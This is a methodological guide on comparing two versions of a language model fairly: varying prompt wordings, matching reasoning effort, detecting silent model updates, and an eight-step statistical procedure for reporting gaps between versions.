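Guo's four gaps for Opus average −66 points, with a standard deviation of 16 and a standard error of 8. Because there are only four, the 95% interval is wide, from about −91 to −41, but it still excludes zero by a large margin. Guo chose the forms deliberately and used nearly the same papers for each, so the interval is only a rough guide to how the gap would vary with other prompts.

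Adding more wordings helps only if they are versions of the same question. If two wordings could have different honest answers, as with "Is tea the better choice?" and "Should I go with tea?", a tester should report the results separately.

### The reasoning setting

Two versions given the same reasoning setting may not reason equally often. In Huang's tests at low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna used no reasoning tokens on 60.5% of requests, compared with 99% for Claude Sonnet 5. Testing the two at that setting would therefore compare a model that sometimes reasons with one that almost never does.

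The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to upgrade may want to compare the versions at their default settings, because most people will use those. Someone studying whether training changed a model's judgment should try to match the number of reasoning tokens used, or test both versions at several reasoning levels and see whether the gap persists. Both need to report the tokens used as well as the setting requested.

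Guo made a limited check of this kind by testing Opus 5.5, the newer version, at medium effort as well as at the higher level used in the main test. It gave 21 of 24 papers the same rating at both levels, and at medium effort it rated four papers favorably instead of three. Less reasoning therefore hardly changed its ratings. Guo did not report the same check for Opus 4.6, so the result does not show that the gap between the versions would be the same at every effort level.

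### When the model changes but its name does not

A dated model name does not guarantee that a later test reaches the same system. Huang documented a model whose behavior changed while its name stayed the same, and therefore treats the request date as part of the measurement. Testers who compare a new version with stored answers from an old one may attribute to the new version a change that happened earlier, under the old name.

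The software between the tester and the model can change too. Huang also examined what command-line tools add to a request, and Guo's experiment with the system prompt shows how much such additions can matter. Two of the three tools that Guo used logged which model produced each answer, but for Google's tool, Guo could record only the name of the model requested.

To detect such changes, a tester can send a fixed set of prompts several times on the first day and again throughout the study. Suppose that 5% of answers differ between repeats on the same day, but 15% differ between the first day and a day two weeks later. If the set is large enough, chance is unlikely to explain the increase, and the tester should look for a change in the model or the software. Both the average score and the number of changed answers matter, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

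Guo mentions two further methods from other researchers. One detects silent updates from token probabilities, so testers can't use it with models that don't provide them, such as GPT-6 Astra. The other has each new judge score a fixed set of texts that people have already labeled. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the judge.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

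1. Before collecting any answers, write down the claim, the smallest difference that would matter and the forms to test. Guo, for instance, decided before testing the random submissions that only a fall of at least 25 points would count as confirmation.

2. Choose questions that are difficult enough for both versions to make errors or, if there is no correct answer, that include some close calls. Present every option equally often in each position and under each label. Add at least two wordings that ask the same thing. For yes-or-no questions, also reverse the question and vary which letter stands for "yes".

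3. Send the prompts to both versions during the same period, alternating between them, and send each prompt at least twice unchanged. With 300 questions, two orders, two wordings, two versions and two requests per prompt, this takes 4,800 requests. If the old version is no longer available, use its stored answers only for forms that the earlier test included.

4. Record the exact model names, the dates, the software and its system prompt, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the reasoning tokens used.

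5. Read a sample of replies from each version and form before trusting the scoring program. Count refusals and unreadable replies separately. If a second reasonable scoring rule changes the result, report both scores.

6. Calculate the gap between the versions for each form, then the average gap and its spread. For questions with correct answers, also count how many changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because repeated replies to one question are not independent evidence. Jensen and colleagues resampled whole scenarios for this reason.

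7. Compare the changes between versions with the changes between exact repeats of each version, using the same number of requests for both. If the study includes several related releases, calculate the averages by version and by family.

8. If the gap has the same direction in every form and exceeds both the uncertainty and the smallest difference that matters, report a difference between the versions and give its range. If the direction depends on the form, report the result separately for each form and make no general claim about which version scores higher. If the average gap is close to zero, use an equivalence test before calling the scores equal, and check whether opposite gaps in different forms have canceled each other out.
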